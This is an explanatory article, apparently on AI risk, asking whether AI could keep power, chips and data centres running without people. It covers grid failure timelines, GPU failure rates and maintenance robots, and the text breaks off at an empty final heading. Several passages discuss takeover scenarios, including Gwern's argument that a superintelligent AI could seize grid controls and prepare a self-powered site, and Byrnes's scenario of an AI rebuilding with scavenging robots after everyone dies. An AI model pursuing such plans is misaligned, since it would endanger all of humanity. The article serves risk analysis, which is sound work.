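# Could robots keep power and industry running without people, and what would an army of killer robots change about AI risk?

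## Why does it matter whether AI needs people to keep the power on?

Most people now use "artificial intelligence" to mean large computer programs that learn from data to hold conversations, write software and, increasingly, operate other machines. People build, power and repair the equipment these programs run on, and no AI system today could keep itself running for long without human help.

Some researchers worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. In the worst outcome they describe, such an AI kills everyone or takes control by force. A common reply is that an AI that killed everyone would also shut itself down, because its computers would stop with nobody left to run the power stations. Whether that reply is right depends less on how clever the AI is than on how much pumps, mines and the supply of spare parts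 rely on people. Even if it is right now, that could change if robots became able to do the work.

### What one running model depends on

A model is the trained AI program, as distinct from the machines it can operate. Developers make one by running calculations over data, around 10^26 of them for a recent leading model, according to Ostrovsky in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. This takes hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that do most AI computing. The finished model then runs on servers in a data centre, where each answer takes roughly 100 trillion calculations.

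An operator can copy a model to a data centre on the other side of a continent, and users would barely notice the added delay. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words. So losing one data centre need not end a model, but losing all of them would.

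Inside the building, the chips sit in racks a little over two metres tall. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about what 100 American homes use and ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside release it to the air. Ostrovsky notes that less than half of the electricity entering an AI data centre reaches the chips, and cooling uses a good part of the rest.

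Data centres get their electricity in different ways. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, needs about a gigawatt, roughly the average consumption of Seattle. Its developers planned to start with on-site gas turbines and connect to the grid later, which would make it depend on transmission lines and other companies' power plants. Data centres also keep backup generators, usually diesel; plans for one site in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 of them. Gas, diesel and water all have to keep arriving. Cooling takes millions of gallons of water a day, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), and the power plants that supply data centres consume far more water than the data centres do.

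All of this equipment wears out, and making replacements requires a second, longer supply chain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, describe that chain in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* They disagree sharply about where AI is heading, but their descriptions of the chain are similar. Miners dig high-purity quartz, factories turn it into silicon wafers, and chip factories, or "fabs", etch circuits into the wafers. Other firms build the lithography machines that fabs use to print the circuit patterns with light. Lee also includes the worker at a particular mine in Chile, the one who climbs a telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable, and the one who crawls under a building to connect it. He adds that thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know the settings that keep one specific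 machine working properly.

### Where the people are

Few of the people AI depends on work at the data centre. Large sites often employ thousands of people during construction but only dozens to a few hundred once they open, according to *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026, Newsweek). Meta expects to keep about 500 permanent workers at a Louisiana site that some 5,000 are building. The contract for the Abilene site requires only 57 permanent jobs, compared with 4,000 construction workers at the peak (Quartz, 2026). The permanent crew works around the clock and includes facility engineers, mechanics, heating and cooling technicians, security guards and people who monitor the screens.

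Much of the work people do in data centres is ordinary and physical. James Waddy, a lead engineer at a million-square-foot data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, logs 30,000 steps a day on rounds that include sniffing for burning equipment and feeling tubes for cracks, according to Hindustan Times' *What it's like to work in one of America's data centers*. The company that runs the site estimates that its data centres are up 99.999% of the time, which leaves about six minutes of outage a year, and it aims to cut that to 30 seconds.

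The number of people who work in data centres is a poor measure of how many people AI needs. CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers* cites a projection of roughly 697,000 permanent jobs across all US data centres, from an advocacy group that Meta formed and that has an incentive to give a high number. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems, counting the whole chain. Lee did not dispute this, though Cotra said she would like someone to go through the chain step by step and count. If the guess is even roughly right, nearly all the human labour that AI depends on is done far from any data centre, by people who may never think of themselves as working on AI.

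In a later 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that removing all humans would cut output by 100% in every major sector of the economy, and that this has always been true. Modern farms have combine harvesters that a medieval peasant could not have imagined, but the harvesters would sit idle without people. The claim is about output over months and years, since a data centre or power plant that is already running does not stop the moment its crew leaves.

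### Robots and autonomous weapons

An AI model on a server cannot tighten a bolt itself. It can ask or pay a person to do it, send commands to equipment that already has computer controls, or operate a robot, which is a machine that senses its surroundings and physically acts on them under the direction of a program. Factory welding arms, driverless cars and walking humanoids are all robots. Most robots do one kind of job, but a general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Cotra expects machines would need something like this to cover the odd jobs along the chain.

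An AI is distinct from the robot it directs. The program may run inside the machine or in a data centre a thousand miles away, and the owner can often replace it. The same model could control a fleet of warehouse robots one day and a fleet of armed drones the next, and a software update could give those drones a different model.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have argued for years over the exact wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, records provisional agreement on a description of such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the type of target in advance or uses it only to destroy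 objects. The description doesn't require an advanced model, so a weapon running a fairly simple program that recognises tanks and steers towards them could qualify.

Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely deployed, according to an Associated Press report republished by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The report covers UN-backed talks in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules.

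### An AI that needs nobody

In a 5 January post, *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a name for the point at which AI stops depending on people. An AI population consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if its AI systems could keep copying themselves without limit even if everyone on Earth suddenly died.

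Cotra offered this as a substitute for a more familiar milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). METR has pointed out that definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a 1997 definition covers systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. The policy writer Dean Ball had recently argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, since the model could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. But she saw little value in the argument, because two people can accept a phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks" and have very different machines in mind.

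People are less likely to talk past each other about whether AI could keep the power on after a plague killed everyone than about whether AGI has arrived. Cotra suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find it absurd to expect self-sufficient AI within ten years. She thinks it is more likely than not in that time, while Lee puts the chance well under 10%. The milestone is useful because it exposes disagreements this large. It also matters for Cotra's work on whether AI could take over the world, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too.

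The definition depends on what people have built and installed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose a model were good enough to operate robots that build and repair power plants, but utilities still used human crews. If those crews died, the model might have no robots to do the work, though Cotra allows that it might find some ingenious way out. She counts this dependence on deployment as a merit, because she expects chipmakers, their suppliers and AI companies to automate their own operations as fast as they can once the technology works, with a lag of no more than a couple of years. That is a judgement about how firms behave, and she calls it an open research problem. If she is wrong, AI could be capable of running the whole chain long before companies deploy it to do so.

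Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested something similar on the social network X by December 2024. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* and Coinlive give slightly different wordings of his post. He defined AGI as an AI powerful enough that, if all humans vanished one day and it had been loaded into robot bodies, it could carry on civilisation by itself. He saw this as the line between a tool that constantly needs human input and a self-sustaining form of life. Buterin's thought experiment assumes the robot bodies, so it tests only the AI's ability, whereas Cotra's definition requires that enough robots already exist in the right places.

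An earlier academic paper, Yamakawa (2024), listed a series of technologies that AI would need to sustain itself and used language models to rate how hard each would be with full, remote or no human support. It concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at the technology levels of the time, but much less with deliberate human help. Ratings from 2024 language models are weak evidence for when AI could become self-sufficient. The distinction between kinds of human support is more useful, because an AI could need people for physical work long after it had stopped needing their expertise.

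Nobody can run the test that either Cotra's or Buterin's definition calls for. Buterin conceded that his was very hard to measure. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, people still do some tasks, and no one is sure how replaceable those people are.

### Four levels of independence

"Keeping itself running" can mean several things that differ a great deal in difficulty, and people who argue about whether AI needs humans often have different ones in mind. Four levels are worth separating:

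- Running unattended for a while. Nobody touches anything, and the equipment works for as long as its fuel, its automatic controls and its luck hold out. This takes no robots at all.
- Maintaining what exists. Something has to find the cracked coolant tube, swap the dead server and mend the fallen power line. Cotra compares this to the way a living body keeps repairing itself. The parts can come out of a warehouse, so the work can continue until the stock runs out.
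- Replacing what wears out. Once the warehouse is empty, something has to manufacture the next chip, pump or transformer. The step up from maintenance is probably the steepest of all, since maintenance mostly takes hands and know-how at sites that already exist, while replacement brings in the fabs, the fabs' own suppliers and the mines.
- Growing. Cotra expects that AI systems could begin by making their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that they would need more chips, more buildings and more power. People currently put a lot of labour into this. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from a Washington think tank, uses figures of about 5 person-years of skilled work for each megawatt of new data centre capacity and 6 for each megawatt of generation. At those rates a one-gigawatt site with its own new power supply takes about 11,000 person-years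 to build.

Cotra's definition is the most demanding on this list because it requires the AI population to keep growing. An AI that could replace everything that wore out but never add chips would not meet her definition, yet it could still outlast humanity. In practice the difference may be small, because a fab that can make a replacement chip can also make an additional one if it has spare capacity.

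Each level is also a matter of degree. The number of people AI needs could fall from tens of millions to one million and then to a few thousand before reaching zero.

Two questions follow. The first is whether human labour protects people in the meantime, and if so, how much and for how long. According to the dependence argument, it does, because an AI has reason not to destroy the workers who keep it running. The second is whether a large force of armed robots would remove that protection, or would be dangerous in itself regardless of which model controlled it.

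## How long would power plants, the grid and data centres run if nobody tended them?

If every operator in North America walked away at once, most of the grid would probably be dark within a day or two. A data centre with full diesel tanks might last a day or two longer. But a hydroelectric station could run for weeks, a solar panel can produce current for decades, and most AI chips would still work years later if something kept them cool and powered. So how long an AI's equipment would keep working without people depends heavily on which of these it uses.

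### Why supply has to match demand every second

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so when someone switches on a kettle, a generator has to deliver the extra power immediately.

In a conventional plant, steam, hot gas or water turns a turbine, which spins a generator. All such generators on one grid turn in step, and their rotation sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers draw more power than the turbines are putting in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, so they all slow down together and the frequency falls. If customers draw less, the rotors speed up. The rotors are heavy enough to smooth out these changes, but only for seconds.

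Automatic controls act within those seconds. A governor on each turbine responds to the change in speed by opening or closing a valve, which usually stops the frequency from drifting further. A computer in the control centre then sends selected plants new output targets every few seconds to bring the frequency back to normal. If the frequency keeps falling, relays at substations disconnect blocks of customers. As a last resort, the generators disconnect themselves, or "trip", because running at the wrong speed can damage a turbine.

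That last control protects the plant but harms the grid, since a plant that trips because power is short makes the shortage worse. Transmission lines have a similar problem. When one fails, its power shifts onto neighbouring lines and may overload them too.

All of this happens too fast for people to do, so a grid would get through its first few minutes without them about as well as it does now. Afterwards, people start reserve plants, reroute power, find out why equipment tripped and bring it back into service. If nobody does that, each trip leaves less spare capacity for the next. People also decide who goes without power when there isn't enough. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump 2022) describes how customers in Texas were disconnected in February 2021, when a winter storm pushed up demand while freezing equipment cut supply.

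### How long each kind of plant would last

The most detailed plant-by-plant estimates come from The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column. A reader asked how long the electricity would stay on in a zombie outbreak, and SDStaff Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power plant control rooms, gave a serious answer. It is undated but came after the blackout of August 2003. The figures below are informed guesses based on Una's experience and conversations with plant operators.

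| Plant | Fuel available | What probably stops it first | Unattended running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 8 to 24 hours or more in the bunkers, 45 to 60 days in the yard | Nobody moves the coal or answers the alarms | 12 to 18 hours for many plants |
| Gas, simple turbine | Pipeline pressure for perhaps 1 to 3 days | Gas pressure falls | Up to about 3 days |
| Gas, combined cycle | The same | The added steam equipment needs attention | 1 or 2 days |
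| Nuclear | About 500 days between refuellings | An alarm that needs an operator, or loss of the grid | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Weeks or months of water behind the dam | Equipment breaks | Days or weeks |
| Wind and solar | None needed | The grid goes down | As long as the grid for most sites, far longer for a site built to run alone |

Coal plants do worst, even though they keep weeks of fuel on site. Bulldozers push coal from the yard onto a conveyor that fills bunkers inside the building, and a plant may start losing output two to four hours after the bulldozers stop. Una also estimated that a typical coal plant raises a critical alarm every one to three hours. Only some of these are minor, such as a reminder to flush the ash system.

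Gas turbines need much less attention. Una had worked at a plant whose simple turbines ran essentially unattended for three days at a time, with operators only turning the output down at night and up again in the morning. Their weak point is the pipeline, because some of the equipment that keeps gas moving runs on electricity. A failing grid can therefore cut off the turbines' gas, which takes down more of the grid.

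Nuclear plants have plenty of fuel, and two operators told Una that a modern one might run by itself for several days. But reactors normally shut down when they lose their connection to the grid, and radioactive decay keeps producing heat after shutdown. Pumps have to remove that heat, and in most designs they rely on diesel generators when the grid is down. A tsunami knocked out those generators at Fukushima in 2011, and three reactors melted down. An abandoned nuclear plant could therefore endanger anything still operating nearby, including robots.

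Una said only that a few small installations might carry on, so the wind and solar row is based on how the electronics work. Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter turns into the alternating current that the grid uses. Most inverters match their timing to the grid's and switch off when the grid loses power, partly to protect people repairing the lines. Large wind turbines also usually need outside power for their controls. A solar site with batteries and an inverter that sets its own timing can keep running without the grid, though the inverter or the battery will probably wear out well before the panels.

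Some changes to the grid since these estimates were made would help it run longer untended, and others would make it fail sooner. When Una wrote, coal supplied about 51% of US electricity. It now supplies less than a fifth, and the plants that replaced it have better automatic controls. But gas now supplies around 40%, which makes much more of the system dependent on pipelines that may lose pressure within three days. The grid also has far more batteries, though most of them hold only a few hours of output.

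### From the first trips to a dead grid

Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours, an unstable system within 12, and most of the United States and Canada without power within 24, except for a few rural areas near dams. After a week, only a few abandoned sites would still be producing power. In National Geographic's own zombie scenario, fossil-fuel plants also shut down within 24 hours for lack of fuel, and each loss disturbs the voltage for the remaining plants.

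The 2003 blackout makes this timetable believable. A fairly minor series of events shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even though every control room was staffed. Operators cut off part of western New York as an island that still had nearly 6,000 megawatts, and later used it to restart the rest of the grid. Una doubted that the island would have formed without the operators.

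An unattended grid that goes down would probably stay down, because restarting one is hard even for people. Most power plants need electricity to start up. After a total collapse, engineers have to carry out a "black start", in which a few plants that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones, feed power to their neighbours one at a time. Joel Gordes of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a group that studies attacks on infrastructure, warned in National Geographic that the generators that survived a large attack might not have enough power between them for a black start.

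Power could last much longer if utilities had time to prepare, as in a slow catastrophe that Una also considered. They would split the grid into islands so that one failure couldn't spread, cut off areas that no longer mattered, and disable alarms that shut plants down for non-critical reasons. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more before they needed fuel, and coal plants could make their stockpiles last six months by running at reduced output. That scenario still has operators in the plants, but much of their work in it is switching and scheduling, which a program with access to the controls could also do. The 24-hour figure is for an unmanaged grid, so it wouldn't apply to one run by an AI that had planned for the loss of its operators.

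### Inside the data centre

When the grid fails, batteries power the servers for a few minutes while diesel generators start automatically. The 238 generators planned for Project Rainier would start this way and run until their tanks were empty. Operators commonly keep one to three days of fuel and rely on deliveries after that, though the amount varies and companies rarely publish it for a particular site. A data centre with its own gas turbines, like the one in Abilene, could keep running without the grid but would still depend on pressure in the gas pipeline.

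A cooling failure could shut a data centre down sooner. If coolant stops flowing past the chips, they slow down and then shut off within minutes. Control systems can switch to a spare pump, but they can't mend a leak, clean a clogged filter or top up the chemicals that stop pipes corroding. The water supply could fail too, since town water systems rely on electric pumps and their own supply of backup fuel.

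Cooling and power equipment lasts a long time when people maintain it. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a study of the French supercomputer Jean Zay, assumes 25 years for the power equipment and 20 for the cooling system. Those lifetimes are for maintained equipment, so they don't show how long a pump would run before its first essential repair.

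### How quickly the chips themselves fail

Most of the alarming failure statistics that AI companies publish are about training, where one fault can stop thousands of chips. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, on up to 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a Meta job using about 32,000 GPUs. That job still spent 95% to 97% of its time training productively. If each interruption had destroyed a server, more than half the servers would have been gone within a year.

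The gap is that large because an interruption often leaves the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, cites two production records. Restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The figures presumably differ so much because the equipment differed and each group counted different things. The software company Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips over 55 days and lists 17 failures. Ten produced a GPU error code. Eight of those ten called for a reset or a reboot, which a program can order, and the other two needed only a software restart.

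In the same cluster, though, only a third of the 12 chains of automatic retries that Lablup examined ended with the job running again. That was still better than the 12.5% for manual recovery. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all the times operators took a machine out of use. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines, and finding the cause took from hours to days. A capable AI might do this diagnostic work without hands, but it couldn't swap out the machine without them.

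Some data-centre hardware needs people to repair or replace it. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many cases going back to the vendor for repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If nobody made repairs, those rates would remove between a fifth and nearly half of the equipment in a year. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports less severe problems among 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the University of Illinois, where each machine was available more than 99% of the time. The newer H100s had memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip as the A100s, but the chips can swap a faulty row of memory for a spare, and this kind of built-in repair dealt with 92% of the H100s' serious memory errors. Staff replaced chips that kept failing.

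AI chips probably last longer than three years. Google has eight-year-old AI chips at full utilization, according to Fortune (2025), and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020. Before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed that chips and servers would last about six years, according to AFP (2025). The research group AI Impacts puts GPU lifetimes at five to seven years. The software engineer Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the widely repeated claim that they last "three years at the most" to a social media post that quoted an unnamed Google employee, apparently from a paid interview for investors.

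Some of these figures describe when owners stop wanting a chip, which can be long before it breaks. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports running a language model with 70 billion parameters on a group of second-hand V100s, data centre chips from 2018. By March 2026 a second-hand V100 sold for $60, having lost 99.4% of its value. An AI that could not get new chips would have good reason to keep old ones like these.

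The best long record comes from Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, but researchers have drawn very different conclusions from it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes the average Titan GPU to have lasted 2.8 years and derives a failure rate of about 30% a year. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 Titan GPUs, with 3,093 from memory errors and 1,127 where the computer lost contact with the GPU. Spread over nearly seven years, that is a little over 3% a year. Goedecke points out that in the coolest part of the cabinets, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years, and between 60% and 90% or more survived six, depending on their position.

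The 30% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest, because at that rate fewer than one chip in five would have survived six years anywhere in the machine. *GATE* doesn't show the calculation behind the 2.8 years, but averaging only the chips that failed, and leaving out those still working at the end, could give a number like that. The lower failure rate is probably closer to the truth for Titan. Today's chips run hotter and harder, so they may well fail more often.

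### A worked example

If 10% of the working chips fail for good each year and nobody repairs or replaces them, the number left from an initial 10,000 after *t* years is 10,000 × 0.9^*t*.

| Permanent failures per year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, close to Titan's record | 9,700 | 9,127 | 8,587 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 7,290 | 5,905 |
| 30%, as in *GATE* | 7,000 | 3,430 | 1,681 |

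The middle row is a reasonable guess for current chips, though it may be too pessimistic. Roughly 270 of the interruptions in the Llama 3 training run involved the GPUs or their memory. If every one had permanently disabled a chip, the annual failure rate would have been about 11%, but many did not.

Even in the bottom row, a lot of computing power is left. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, but a single rack of 72 can run one. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, 10,000 chips would take more than 40 years to dwindle to 72. Failures would speed up as the electronics aged, but something other than the gradual loss of chips would stop an abandoned data centre first.

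A failure in shared equipment would stop it much sooner. Suppose all 10,000 chips depend on one cooling system, and it fails on day 21. At a 10% annual failure rate, about 9,940 chips would still be in working order, but none could run without cooling.

Spare equipment helps less than it seems to, because its value depends on repair. An invented example is a cooling loop with two pumps, either of which is enough, where each pump has a 20% chance of failing in any year. If a technician fixes a broken pump within a day, the two will almost never be out together. With no technician, the chance that both have failed is 4% after one year and 45% after five. The effect is general, so the record of a staffed data centre is a poor guide to how an empty one would perform. In the Meta job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, cooling caused only two of 678 interruptions, but people were maintaining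 the cooling throughout.

Network faults also matter. At Alibaba, about 0.05% of the switches that connect a rack to the rest of the network crash or suffer critical errors each month, or 0.6% a year, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That is well below the failure rate of the chips, but each crash can cut off everything connected through the switch. Newer designs tie chips together more tightly, and Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that operators of Nvidia's 72-chip racks must now plan for problems that affect many linked trays of servers at once. If 10% of chips fail each year, the chance that all 72 in a rack survive the year is about one in 2,000, so an untended rack would need software that can work around dead chips.

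### Would an AI need the grid at all?

So far the estimates support the view that an AI which killed everyone would soon lose its power. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disputed this in an online comment, replying to someone who had argued that the grid would fail soon after humanity died out. Gwern asked how soon, and on what evidence, and argued that solar panels and radioisotope generators, which make electricity from the heat of radioactive decay, would last indefinitely with no intervention, and that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run by themselves for weeks or months.

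Gwern's estimate for nuclear plants is more optimistic than that of the operators Una spoke to, who thought a week was about the limit. Radioisotope generators do last for decades, but they produce very little power. The type on NASA's recent Mars rovers produces around 110 watts, so a single 100-kilowatt rack would need about 900 of them. Gwern's claims about hydroelectricity and solar panels are better supported.

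The rest of the comment matters more, because it drops the assumption that nobody is in charge. Gwern expected a superintelligent AI to have planned for its power supply. It could take over the computers already embedded in grid equipment, shut down unneeded equipment in an orderly way, stockpile energy, or arrange beforehand for a data centre with its own power plant. Amazon had bought a data centre next to a nuclear station without raising suspicion. The AI would need only one working site to restart from, and every new solar farm adds another possible site. Gwern didn't think an AI would prefer this plan, and compared it to chemotherapy, which some people choose though nobody wants it.

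Una's slow-catastrophe scenario gives this some support, since planning there extended the running time from days to months. But planning alone would not be enough for the AI. A dedicated power plant still has valves that stick and filters that clog, and the comment relies on unspecified robots and drones to deal with them. Neither Gwern nor the critics have worked out how long one well-prepared site could last.

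In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that a small team could one day go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence very quickly and with very little computing power. One commenter objected that such an AI would still depend on human logistics, because its robots, chips and solar cells would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. The commenter guessed that if an AI wrecked civilisation before automating the economy, it would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild.

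Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots scavenge for parts. Each extra chip and panel they bring back lets the AI run another copy of itself, and each robot they assemble from salvaged parts speeds up the work. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months. Solar cells last 30 years, he argued, and chips can last for decades. An AI that couldn't replace its chips would keep them clean and unusually cool. If one robot broke, the other could repair it. Making new chips would take a long while, but the AI would have all the time it needed.

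The commenter answered that the generators would fail, the grid would collapse within days, and after two weeks at most the AI would have no power to build anything. Byrnes replied that the story included a solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He granted that home solar systems like those in his area switch off when the grid goes down. But he argued that a resourceful electrical engineer could get round that with car batteries, some wire and the electronics already attached to the panel, so an equally capable AI with a robot should be able to do the same.

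The commenter then conceded, having not realised that the AI was running on solar power alone. They agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, slowly and painfully, and would threaten humanity's existence if its aims were wrong.

The evidence on hardware supports Byrnes, since panels last that long and the Titan chips in the coolest positions lasted best. The commenter was also right about the grid. They ended up agreeing that a grid failure doesn't stop an AI that doesn't use the grid. This settles less than it might seem to, because the thought experiment assumes the AI is small enough to run without the grid.

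Today's leading AI models need a lot of power. A modern Nvidia rack draws about 1.4 kilowatts for each of its 72 chips. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over nights and cloudy days, so running one chip around the clock takes about 20 panels plus batteries, roughly what a house with solar power might have. The whole rack needs some 1,400 panels. Thousands of solar farms are that large, but two robots would have to do a lot of wiring before the backup fuel ran out. Byrnes expects this problem to disappear because he thinks human-level AI will eventually run on something like a single gaming GPU. The commenter expected the first dangerous systems to need far more than that, and did not withdraw the point.

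The argument also depends on an assumption about the robots. Byrnes noted that students had built remote-controlled machines for about $20,000 that could vacuum and cook a meal. Another commenter, discussing a version of the story with a single robot, suspected that each robot built from scrap would be a bit clumsier and less reliable than the one that made it, and that the work would wear out the original. If so, the robot population would shrink instead of doubling, however long the solar panels lasted.

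## How much of this maintenance do machines already do?

Machines now do much of the monitoring and a growing share of the inspection on power grids and in data centres, but people still do nearly all the repairs. Most of the repair robots that utilities and AI companies started using in 2025 and 2026 do one step of a job where people have placed them, while an operator watches or steers.

Monitoring and inspection only find faults, so by themselves they do little to extend how long a grid could run untended. Repairs do extend that time, but they vary a lot in difficulty. A crew can schedule a planned repair and prepare the site, while an emergency repair has to happen wherever something broke, possibly at night in a storm.

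Robots also differ in how much they do by themselves. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, a paper from Microsoft Research, proposed a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars:

- Level 0: technicians do everything by hand.
- Level 1: a technician operates a device that helps with the task.
- Level 2: a machine does a specialised task under human supervision, or a person controls it from a distance.
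- Level 3: a machine does a whole task from start to finish with limited supervision.
- Level 4: machines do every repair with no supervision.

The scale was meant for data centres, but it also works for power lines, and the repair robots used in both settings are mostly at Level 2. At that level, a person may steer the robot by remote control, and people may also have to drive it to the site and hoist it into place. A capable AI might be able to take over the steering, because the robot's body can evidently do the job. The AI would need more robots to do the driving and hoisting.

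### Power stations

Many hydroelectric stations have had no permanent staff for decades. An operator in a regional control centre starts the turbines and sets their output, and a travelling crew visits to inspect and repair them. Small gas plants that run only at peak demand often work the same way, as do most wind and solar farms. A capable AI could probably do the operator's job, which is reading screens and sending commands, but not the crew's.

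Larger plants keep more people on site. A combined-cycle gas plant typically employs a few dozen people, and an American nuclear plant employs between 500 and 800. Nuclear plants also bring in roughly a thousand contractors for a few weeks whenever they shut down to refuel, because workers can then open equipment that is too hot or too radioactive to touch while the reactor runs.

The robots in power stations mostly inspect. Drones fly inside boilers, and magnetic crawlers measure the thickness of pipes and tank walls, so nobody has to put up scaffolding. NUAA's *2025年度贵州省科学技术奖拟申报成果公示*, a nomination for a provincial science prize, describes a Chinese project that has developed robots for power stations, lines and substations. The project's customers, in more than 20 provinces, include the nuclear company CGN and the generating company Datang. Because it is a nomination, it presents the work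 favourably, and the customer list is little evidence of how much labour the robots have replaced.

Some robots repair wind turbines. Rain and grit wear away the front edge of a blade, and companies such as Aerones hoist a machine up the blade on ropes to sand, fill and recoat the edge. Technicians rig the ropes and control the machine. On solar farms, the American power company AES has used a robot called Maximo to lift heavy panels onto their frames, but people still do the wiring.

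### Monitoring and inspecting the grid

At a substation, transformers change the voltage and switches connect one line to another. In Hunan province, staff in a central control room watch all the 500-kilovolt substations through robots, cameras and sensors, according to Hunan Daily's *国网湖南电力建设坚强智慧电网，照亮三湘大地现代化新征程* (2026). Software makes a first diagnosis and passes anything abnormal to the staff. The operator on duty can call up thermal images, run a routine patrol or work a switch with a mouse click.

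Most American substations have had no permanent staff for decades, so this is less new than it sounds. But it matters for how long the grid could run unattended, because Una's slow-catastrophe scenario relied heavily on this kind of switching, and Hunan's operators already do it without going to the site.

Drones have changed inspection more than any other machine. In Hunan, they now fly set routes along every line of 35 kilovolts and above, and Hunan Daily reports that they are more than five times as efficient as inspectors on foot. In the city of Huai'an, drones cover more than 6,000 kilometres of transmission lines, 26,000 kilometres of local lines and nearly 200 substations a year, according to CRI's *State Grid Huai’an Power Supply Company* (2025). Software there finds defects in the pictures and sends repair orders to the organisation responsible for the equipment. CRI, a state broadcaster,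 reports that the software is over 90% accurate. Across 32,000 kilometres of line, the remaining errors could still mean many wasted trips if they are false alarms, or many missed faults if they are not.

Some drones also launch and recharge without a person present. Shenyang has three docks from which drones patrol lines up to 3 kilometres away, according to Xinhua's *State Grid in Shenyang deploys AI-powered drones for smart grid inspection* (2026). Together, the docks cover at most 85 square kilometres, well under 1% of the municipality. A much larger rollout is under way. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that the drone maker DJI won a contract worth 1.83 billion yuan, about $250 million, to supply State Grid with inspection drones and docks. State Grid, which is state-owned, runs the grid in 26 Chinese provinces and serves more than 1.1 billion people.

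Crawling robots may help where drones can't see enough. China Southern Power Grid, the country's other big grid company, has deployed a snake-like robot in Kunming that moves along power lines and gets past obstacles, according to People's Daily Online's *Snake-like robot crawls along power lines to inspect safety* (2026).

Western utilities use drones in much the same way. In Britain, pilots in a central control room will fly them close to live lines across the network, according to National Grid's *Powering the Future*. The company expects to keep its helicopter and human inspections too. Idaho National Laboratory's *Drones for Maintenance Inspections* (2026) rates the technology at 8 to 9 on a nine-point readiness scale and describes its purpose as data collection only. The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid says its surveys and image analysis still involve manual steps.

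Even excellent inspection drones leave most maintenance work to people. As an invented example, suppose inspection takes 30% of a utility's maintenance hours and drones make it five times as fast. Inspection then takes 6% of the original hours, but the other 70% haven't changed, so the utility still needs about three-quarters of its maintenance staff. It may even need more of them for a while, because better inspection finds more things to repair.

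### Repairs on live wires

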